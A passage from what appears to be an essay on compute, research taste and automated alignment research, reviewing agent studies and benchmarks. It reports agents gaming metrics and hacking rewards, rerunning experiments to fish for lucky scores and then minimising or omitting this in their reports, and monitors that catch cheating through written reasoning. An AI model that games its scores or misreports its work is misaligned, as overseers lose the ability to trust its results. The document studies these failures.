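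Rank and colleagues ran a small, roughly similar test by varying how long agents had on the processor. After one hour, agents reached about 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. When given 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. More processor time also gives the agent more time to think, so the test doesn't isolate compute. But an agent that leaves half its processor time unused isn't short of compute. It has either run out of useful things to do or failed to notice that there are more.

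### Access to large models

Some experiments remain impossible even for researchers with good agents and plenty of money. Suppose someone outside the large laboratories wants to know whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made a particular production model less honest. The researcher needs copies of the model from before, during and after that training, and only the laboratory has them. Prompting the finished model won't answer the question, and training a smaller, freely available model in a similar way provides only a proxy.

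Researchers inside a laboratory can lose access as well. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work with Astra to higher-security environments. The following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease.

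People still had the compute and found other uses for it, but they had lost permission to use it on the strongest model. OpenAI doesn't say whether the replacement experiments were as informative. For questions about Astra's own behaviour, they can't have been a full substitute.

The agents can also refuse to help. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn set them. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to stop the answers from leaking into training data, so outsiders can't tell what caused the refusals. Alignment researchers often need material that looks harmful, such as prompts designed to make a model misbehave, so refusals could be a particular nuisance for them.

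### Why scarce compute makes taste more valuable

People who think taste is the bottleneck can fairly reply to the argument from compute that choosing the right experiments matters more when a team can run only a few. Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste by how efficiently a researcher uses compute, so one who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's taste. On their tasks, the best model had 2.3 times the taste of the expert baseline, meaning it needed less than half as much compute, though the margin of error was wide.

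In the production function, this means multiplying K by the researcher's taste. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, doubling taste before the agents arrive raises research effort from 1 to 1.33, an improvement of a third. Once there is ten times as much labour, doubling taste raises it from 1.82 to 3.33, an improvement of 83%. The same gain in taste therefore helps much more when labour is plentiful and compute is scarce. A team can be short of both compute and taste, and the shortage of compute may be why its poor choices set the research back so much.

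Doubling compute would have the same effect as doubling taste in this example, so the function doesn't show which one is the bottleneck. In practice, that depends on which is easier to get. A laboratory can buy more processors at a known price, but it can't buy twice as much taste.

Taste also affects how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu suggest that extra labour could reduce the number of experiments needed if researchers used it to find better ideas, choose more carefully among them and refine them in small tests. Agents that choose badly would make the queue for processors longer.

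The same point applies to their version with large experiments, which includes a term for how well researchers can extrapolate from small ones. If tests at a thousandth of the full size reliably predict full-size results, the same compute allows a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this term fixed when they estimate σ. But designing a small experiment that predicts a large one is difficult and takes experimental taste, and people or models who got better at it would be less limited by compute.

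The reply fails when a team can't afford the decisive experiment. Suppose a team has $50,000 and the smallest informative run costs $420,000. Good taste might keep it from wasting money on uninformative runs, and a multiplier of 3 would make its budget go as far as $150,000, but that still wouldn't pay for the run. The team would have to find a cheaper experiment that answers the same question, and there may not be one. Taste can't replace access either, though it can help a researcher recognize early that a question is out of reach and work on another.

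Faulty execution also weakens the reply, because good choices depend on correct results. Imagine a researcher has a good idea for reducing sycophancy and asks an agent to test it. The agent accidentally evaluates the original model instead of the trained one, finds no improvement and writes a clear report. The researcher sensibly drops the idea and uses the remaining compute on a worse one. Better taste might have made the researcher suspicious of the result, but more reliable code would have prevented the error.

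Taste is also much less useful for saving compute when experiments are very cheap. At $30 a run, a team with twenty ideas can try them all for $600, so which idea the team would have picked no longer matters much.

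## The case that cheap search on measurable problems can replace taste

Trying every idea helps only if there is a way to identify the best one. On outcome-gradable problems, a score does this, so some researchers think many agents trying many ideas don't need good intuition. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested this view on alignment problems.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came to this view after an agent improved on his own work. He had trained models for two decades and had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, and he thought he had done it fairly well. He then let an agent run experiments overnight, and it found one setting he had forgotten and others he hadn't tuned enough, as he explains in No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, Autoresearch and the Loopy Era of AI*. The settings interact, so changing one means adjusting the others,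 which is tedious for a person but easy for an agent that can start another test straight away.

Karpathy advises giving the agent an objective, a metric and limits on what it may change, then letting it run without human involvement. In a laboratory that worked this way, people and an automated scientist would add ideas to a single queue, and agents would test them and keep whatever worked. People's opinions of an idea wouldn't decide what happened to it. Karpathy thinks researchers have far too much confidence in those opinions.

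Karpathy limits this advice to areas with an objective metric. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he doesn't expect progress on easily checked tasks to carry over smoothly to others: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse." His own example, tuning a training run, is also an easy case because it involves many small changes and a clear measure of success. A blog post, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as feeling that he is becoming a bottleneck in knowing what to build and why it is worth doing, which is a problem of selection that a metric can't solve.

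### How many poor guesses can beat a few good ones

The arithmetic behind this position is simple. If each idea works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an expert's ideas work one time in five and an agent's only one time in fifty. An expert who tests 5 ideas has a 67% chance of finding one that works. Agents that test 150 ideas have a 95% chance, even though each of their ideas is only a tenth as likely to work.

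But the ideas have to be different. If the 150 attempts are minor variations on 10 ideas, and all variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the agents' chance falls to 18%.

The score also has to be accurate. Suppose it passes one bad idea in twenty. On average, the expert's 5 tests then produce 1 good idea and 0.2 bad ones that pass, while the agents' 150 tests produce 3 good ideas and about 7 bad ones that pass. So 83% of the expert's ideas that pass are good, compared with 29% of the agents'. The expert could tolerate this error rate, but it becomes the main problem for agents testing a great many ideas.

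Real agents do better than this calculation suggests, because they learn from each score before choosing what to try next.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, the weak teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the strong student 4 billion. The task was to look at two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. As a formula, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

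PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on the true answers. In the earlier example, with the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the student gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing findings and code. They proposed ideas, trained models and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They reached 0.97 within five days, or 800 agent-hours. This cost about $18,000, including compute, or $22 per agent-hour.

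Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of the stranger methods, overlap density, favours training examples whose labels match those of examples that the strong model represents similarly internally, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. These successes are evidence against relying on expert intuition, though the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had written down a prediction for every direction before the runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste only means choosing the directions that turn out best, researchers may need "just diversity" instead of taste.

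The agents' many attempts replaced human foresight about which idea would win, but the agents also supplied some taste of their own. Wen and colleagues prefer them to evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and modifies the ideas with the best scores without analyzing why they did well. Such a program might abandon a promising idea because one training run went wrong, while an agent can read the logs, correct a setting and try again. Agents that planned their own work also tested doubtful assumptions with little compute before starting full training, and they did better than agents that had to follow a fixed workflow. These observations come from development runs and are preliminary, but diagnosing a failed run and designing a small test both take experimental taste.

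### Why the agents needed different starting points

Nine agents with the same idea achieve little more than one. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. On one team, each agent was assigned its own vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for studying a model's internal workings) or changing how much weight each training example gets, while agents on the other team were assigned none. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. But even the team without directions reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

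To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread over categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. H is 3.2 bits when nine agents work in nine different families, 0.9 bits when six work in one family and three in another, and zero when all nine work in the same family. The agents without assigned directions soon gathered in a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse", and assigning directions prevented it.

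The directions led the agents to try different ideas but didn't indicate which idea would work best. The comparison didn't include directions assigned at random from a long list, so the benefit may have come from the variety of directions rather than from anyone's judgment about which were promising.

More detailed guidance made things worse. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of these ideas again clustered around self-training, and others sounded principled but didn't work. Agents that committed to these ideas used compute that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

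### Whether the discoveries worked elsewhere

The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high because agents could submit unlimited predictions, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit those test questions. Results on other data are more informative.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, and these were much worse for code.

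Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR in the technical account is 0.78, well below the best. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own preference between the two answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

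The trial illustrates a general risk, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge, that agents find tricks specific to the models and data they work with. A high score may then reflect the test conditions more than progress on the problem. But one trial of one method isn't enough to conclude that the agents' discoveries fail at scale.

### Ten alignment failures

In their August study, the source of the earlier sycophancy example, Chen and colleagues applied a similar approach to ten faults. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the literature. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and another model checked its code for rule violations. The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the test questions.

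For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented and tested the methods. The faults in the table include prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, and jailbreaks, where a cleverly worded request gets a model to help with something harmful.

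| Fault | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Methods tried | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 44 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 163 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 151 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 152 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 162 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 200 | no human ideas |
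| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 221 | 7.4 |

The agents did better than the human proposals on all seven faults for which there were any. The best human proposals closed 68% of the gap on deception, 12% on sycophancy and 10% on jailbreaks. The agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods worked better outside the original test than those from the weak-to-strong experiment did. One likely reason is that the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, so a trick that worked on only one was of little use.

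Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) renamed the study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure. The main results are unchanged. The new abstract calls the human proposals "one-shot" and says the agents' methods "largely" preserve the model's general abilities, a qualifier missing from the first report.

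The weaker wording about general abilities is justified. Instruction following fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Those five drops are close to the largest the capability check would have allowed. An agent searching for the best safety score has no reason to protect an ability beyond what the check requires.

In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is much more encouraging for production models than the earlier trial on Sonnet 4. But the agent was optimizing the Petri audit score, which was also the measure of success, and the comparison covers only the ten faults.

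### Human ideas as starting points

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a person tells them where to begin. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human proposal, with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve it, and drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores.

In a second test, on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared variety across seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. Neither kind of help improved the results. The teams with five different ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with a shared idea) but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3.

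This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong experiment, where different starting points helped a lot, but Wen and colleagues gave agents vague directions, while Chen and colleagues gave them complete proposals. An agent with a vague direction, such as reweighting the data, can find something new to try after each failure, whereas one with a complete proposal may exhaust it in a few attempts and then switch to whatever is leading the scoreboard, as the agents in the jailbreak test apparently did. The result also fits the earlier finding that specific ideas prepared in advance didn't help, although those ideas came from Claude.

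The problems may also differ in how much exploration helps. In the weak-to-strong experiment, several unrelated approaches worked, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93 for the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe, so exploring helped. On jailbreaks, every kind of team settled on a single family of methods. If one family is best and the literature already points to it, trying a variety of methods would help little. Chen and colleagues also found no link across the ten faults between how widely agents explored and how well they did.

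Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the weak-to-strong comparison used only one team for each condition. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their own system to see which mattered, results from repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than the effects they were looking for.

The studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows that agents benefit from an expert's opinion about which method will work. To find out why directions helped in only one case, researchers could test vague and specific directions on both problems, some from experts and some chosen at random, with several teams for each combination.

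Still, even the agents without human proposals had human ideas to draw on, because all of them had the literature survey. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a variation of one published technique. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%. Search may therefore have replaced the taste of a researcher proposing ideas to the agents while still drawing on the taste of researchers who had published on the problem.

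### How much the comparison with people shows

The agents made far more attempts than the people. On deception, the agents' result was the best of 163 methods, and the human result was the best of six. As Chen and colleagues point out, taking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is.

This objection weakens the claim that agents have better taste than people much more than it weakens the claim that search can replace taste, because search is supposed to work by making more attempts. The cost matters more here. The five agents on deception passed the best human idea after 9.7 hours, or about 48 agent-hours, and the six people had up to eight hours each, or up to 48 hours in total. At Chen and colleagues' rates, the agents' time cost about $200 and the people's up to $7,200, although the agents' figure excludes the cost of the processors for training.

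A more serious problem is that the agents saw their scores and the people didn't. The score is a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if one benchmark doesn't improve. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who learned that one benchmark hadn't improved might have fixed the problem quickly.

The best human and agent proposals for deception shared a central idea, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. The agents' advantage here probably came more from repeated testing than from a better original idea. Comparing the human proposals with the agents' first proposals, made before the agents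 had seen any scores, would be a fairer test of taste.

The human baselines may also have been weak. In the weak-to-strong experiment, two people tuned existing methods, so 0.23 is a poor guide to what they could have invented in the same time. The researchers in the August study averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people at leading laboratories might have had better incentives, more resources and more time. A stronger baseline would narrow the gap on some faults, but it would have to be much stronger to close the gap on jailbreaks, where the agents scored 67% and the best human idea scored 10%.

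Agents can also hack the reward, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents exploited accidental patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring system. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues disqualified the cases they detected. In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

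The monitor could rely on the agents' written reasoning because their attempts to cheat still tended to appear there. Anthropic warns that this may not hold for future models. People can miss cheating too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about agent runs at the research organization Arcadia Impact, describes a researcher who knew the task well but failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

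### Whether choosing the metric is itself taste

Anthropic agrees with Wen and colleagues that the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations. It suggests that agents might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise require a researcher with excellent taste. The hard part would then be making sure the results are trustworthy.

The experiments support this quite well. Wen and colleagues built three sets of test problems and worked hard to make them resistant to hacking, but only the chat problems were resistant enough for the main search. On the math and code problems, the agents found ways to get high scores without using the weak teacher, so those problems were useful only for checking methods found elsewhere.

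Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the metric. They ran three teams on jailbreaks with the same agents and target model, but gave each team a different benchmark to improve. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when they tested each team's winning method on benchmarks it wasn't developed on, the average change was close to zero. In a similar test on prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark and 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. The agents searched well, but optimizing a single narrow metric did little for the wider problem.

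Even with several benchmarks, raising the score may eventually stop making a model much safer. Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions on the scoreboard for two faults and ran the Petri audit on the resulting models. The audit rates behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the scoreboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle. Perhaps the benchmarks could no longer identify safer methods, or perhaps such small models couldn't become much safer. With only four methods for each fault, Chen and colleagues can't tell which. If the benchmarks were the limit, more search would have added little, but a better metric would have helped.

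Designing a metric is partly a matter of following rules, and these results support using as many different benchmarks as possible. The limits on the search also need care, and the experiments support restricting agents as little as possible. When Chen and colleagues limited agents working on sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning but let them build any training data, the agents tried more methods than in any other run but closed just 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for agents free to use any training method.

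Other choices can't be made by following a rule. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve larger models on ten safety measures at once, the researchers had to consider how a model could score well without becoming safer. A model that produces gibberish never says anything harmful, so they added a check for coherence. A model might also recognize that it is being tested, so they added a check for that too. Thinking of these possibilities and judging that the ten measures covered what matters required research taste.

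The original version of the August study said its advantage was having "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determine whether a fix works. The revised version refers to benchmarks specified in advance instead of open-ended human judgment. The revised wording is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

The claim that search replaces taste and the claim that taste is the bottleneck are closer than they first appear. Search can replace much of the skill of predicting which training method will work, but not the skill of deciding what to measure. It also makes mistakes in choosing what to measure more harmful, because agents will find and exploit them. Different people may have these two skills, so a laboratory that believes Wen and colleagues should look for researchers who are good at noticing how a test could mislead, even if they have poor instincts about training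 methods.

Agents might eventually take over some of this work too. Chen and colleagues propose one system that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test, and another that would predict which faults the next generation of models is likely to have. At Arcadia Impact, one run went surprisingly well even though the agents reached the top of their metric almost immediately. This is only one case, but it suggests that agents can sometimes do useful work when they have no score left to improve.

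### Where search stops being cheap or measurable

The August study's 30-minute training runs let agents try hundreds of methods. The runs on larger models were much more expensive. Twelve agents, each with eight H100 processors, worked for seven days on a single model, using about 16,000 processor hours. At the rental prices Rank and colleagues give, that costs $40,000 to $48,000 per model, excluding the agents and the audits. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious faults to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so even one reliable measurement could take many long runs. At these prices, the earlier argument that scarce compute makes taste more valuable applies again.

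Many alignment problems have no agreed score, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research on these problems could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong training will help. If a weak supervisor can train a stronger model well, people could use the same methods to train agents to judge work that is hard to score, such as the planning of a research project.

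This would extend search to problems that now depend on taste, but it requires a training method that works in settings very different from the one where the agents found it. So far, their best method has recovered less than half the gap on code, and the one they tried in production made no clear difference. Such a method is also hard to check on fuzzy tasks, because calculating a PGR requires the accuracy of a student trained on true answers, and these tasks have no agreed set of true answers.

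## Whether better choice of experiments saves compute

When compute is scarce, the value of research taste depends on how much compute it saves. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) described research taste as a multiplier on compute.

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn measured this multiplier for experimental taste with their benchmark, TasteVal. The best models now outperform the experts on it, but agents do much worse in tests where they must devise a new method or work without feedback.

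### How TasteVal separates choosing from coding

The participant describes each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 implements it on one H100 and writes a report. Claude isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. If a description leaves out something important, Claude must mark the experiment as failed and explain what was missing. It must not suggest a next step or draw conclusions. Two other language models enforce these rules, one checking the descriptions and the other the reports.

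Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published a similar, unused one. The researcher chooses 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Much of the pool is spam, navigation menus and machine translation, and it has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A small model trains on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the text, how often to repeat the scarce Zulu documents, and which of these questions to test first.

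After each experiment, the researcher sees a score on a validation set. The final result is the score on a separate, hidden test set. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 use or 120 hours of elapsed time, and the researcher's thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline, which is a demanding standard because a model's result is an average over six runs per task.

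### What the multiplier measures

Jaffe and Sherburn call their measure of taste the compute multiplier. If the expert baseline took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. They count the weaker run's whole budget but only the hours the stronger run took to first reach that score.

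The performance multiplier compares only final results, not the compute used to reach them. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, so a model that ends at 1.5 has a performance multiplier of 1.5 however long it took.

| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
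| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Expert baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one model.

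The figures for the oldest models are also less direct. Any run that ends below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, however bad it was. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline.

An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary and processor time. A model that only matched the experts' use of compute would therefore still be far cheaper for work of this kind.

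A researcher who can't see the code might miss something that a programmer would notice, so the division of labour could have held the models back. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80) when it worked alone and 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) when it directed a separate coder. The difference is well within the uncertainty, although the data can't rule out a handicap of up to about 30% from dividing the work. The comparison also doesn't show whether better code would have helped, because Opus 4.8 wrote the code in both versions.

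### Why compute savings grew faster than scores

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

Both trends can hold because later hours of work on a problem usually improve the score less than earlier ones. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25, although its final score is only 10% lower than the expert's. A later model reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and ends at 1.1, so its compute multiplier is 40/10 = 4. The later model's final score is about a fifth higher than the earlier model's, but its compute multiplier is 16 times as high.

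The real results show a similar pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier rose 4-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose about 8-fold. The faster growth since December may therefore come partly from models reaching the level where the experts' own progress had slowed. At that level, a small improvement in the result is equivalent to many hours of compute.

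Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the recent doubling time under various other assumptions, and the typical estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. But these estimates are based on less than ten months of releases, and the doubling time is longer if every run is cut short.

A compute multiplier of 2.3 would let an alignment team that wants many fixes as good as an expert's produce them in less than half the processor time. The performance multiplier of 1.14 is much less impressive, but it is more relevant if the team needs a method much better than anything an expert would find. The compute multiplier applies to experiments run one after another. Using twice as many processors at once wouldn't necessarily have the same effect as halving the time, because a researcher learns from each result before choosing the next experiment.

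### How the models save compute

The models didn't save compute by inventing better methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one contains a part that isn't in the literature.

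No model's submission used an invented method, and Fable found none among about 1,600 other experiments from the strongest runs. In runs with a compute multiplier of 0.5 or more, most submissions were composed. But the experts didn't invent any methods either, and their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The tasks seem to reward good combinations of known techniques, so they are a poor test of whether models are worse than people at having new ideas.

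Part of the models' advantage comes from thinking more between experiments. At low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.0 had compute multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It often used the time to predict numerical results and decide in advance when it would stop an experiment, and it read much more of the literature. This version was 1.38 times as efficient with compute as the ordinary maximum-effort version, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may be no improvement.

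The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%, or roughly $140 a run judging from Jaffe and Sherburn's other figures. A multiplier of 1.38 saves about 11 of the 40 processor hours, or about $28, so buying more processor time would be cheaper at this scale. If the same multiplier held for larger experiments, the thinking would pay for itself once each experiment used more than about five processors.

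The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest results first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

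People also supervised the work more closely. They cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments per run, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1. All 24 experts asked about the coder's progress, typically 28 times in a run, whereas in about a third of the model runs the model never asked.

These habits may not lower the models' scores much on TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise. They could be much more harmful in alignment research. If a model trained with one method scores 3 percentage points higher on honesty than a model trained with another, a researcher who doesn't know how much results vary between repeated runs can't tell whether the difference is real.

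### A larger budget and a harder goal

Noise was a bigger problem in InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that asks agents to develop a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 processor hours, 75 times as many as in a TasteVal run, to develop a technique for the later stages of training. They also did their own coding. Owen and Bye compared the models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

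On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Averaging repeated runs is good practice, but keeping only the best one inflates the score. The transcripts show that both agents recognized this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

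Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data didn't match its results either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it fell short of the original score. They conclude that execution remains a bottleneck, along with finding ideas.

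That conclusion seems right, though the case of Fable 5.1 also involves taste. When a technique that has worked for others fails, a good researcher suspects the new code before giving up on the technique. Better programming might have prevented the negative results, but with better judgment Fable 5.1 might not have accepted them.

The test can't show that the agents have worse taste than a typical researcher. Owen and Bye didn't give human researchers the same 3,000 hours and starting point, and many of them might also have found nothing as good as SDPO. Owen and Bye also used only one problem, and they chose a human innovation that they already knew had worked. But the test does show that a model can have a high compute multiplier on short tasks and still fail to carry out a longer project that needs a new idea.

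### What happens without a visible score

A TasteVal participant sees a reliable score after each experiment. To find out how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which participants had no validation set and didn't know how the final score worked. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, a much weaker model.

The multipliers roughly halved, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had access to the score when they set the baseline, and they would presumably have done worse without it too. The models might therefore compare better with experts who also lacked the score.

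Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and these tests often predicted the final score poorly. Designing a substitute for a missing measure is the part of TasteVal that most resembles alignment research.

Working toward a hidden score is still easier than many alignment problems. The score was a definite number, and Jaffe and Sherburn tried to describe the tasks clearly enough that success wouldn't depend on a lucky guess. Someone testing whether a model is scheming may have no correct score to guess.

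The choice of tasks also limits what TasteVal shows about alignment. Modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts, two of the topics that Jaffe and Sherburn name, are close to alignment. Others, such as selecting training data, belong to capabilities research. Because the tasks are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the models were as efficient on the alignment problems as on the rest. All the tasks are easy to verify, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes.

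TasteVal doesn't measure problem selection, which matters when people use its results in forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the probability that improving taste would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. But this calculation assumes that problem selection improves as fast as the skills TasteVal does measure. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation and don't present it as a forecast.

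### Choosing before any results arrive

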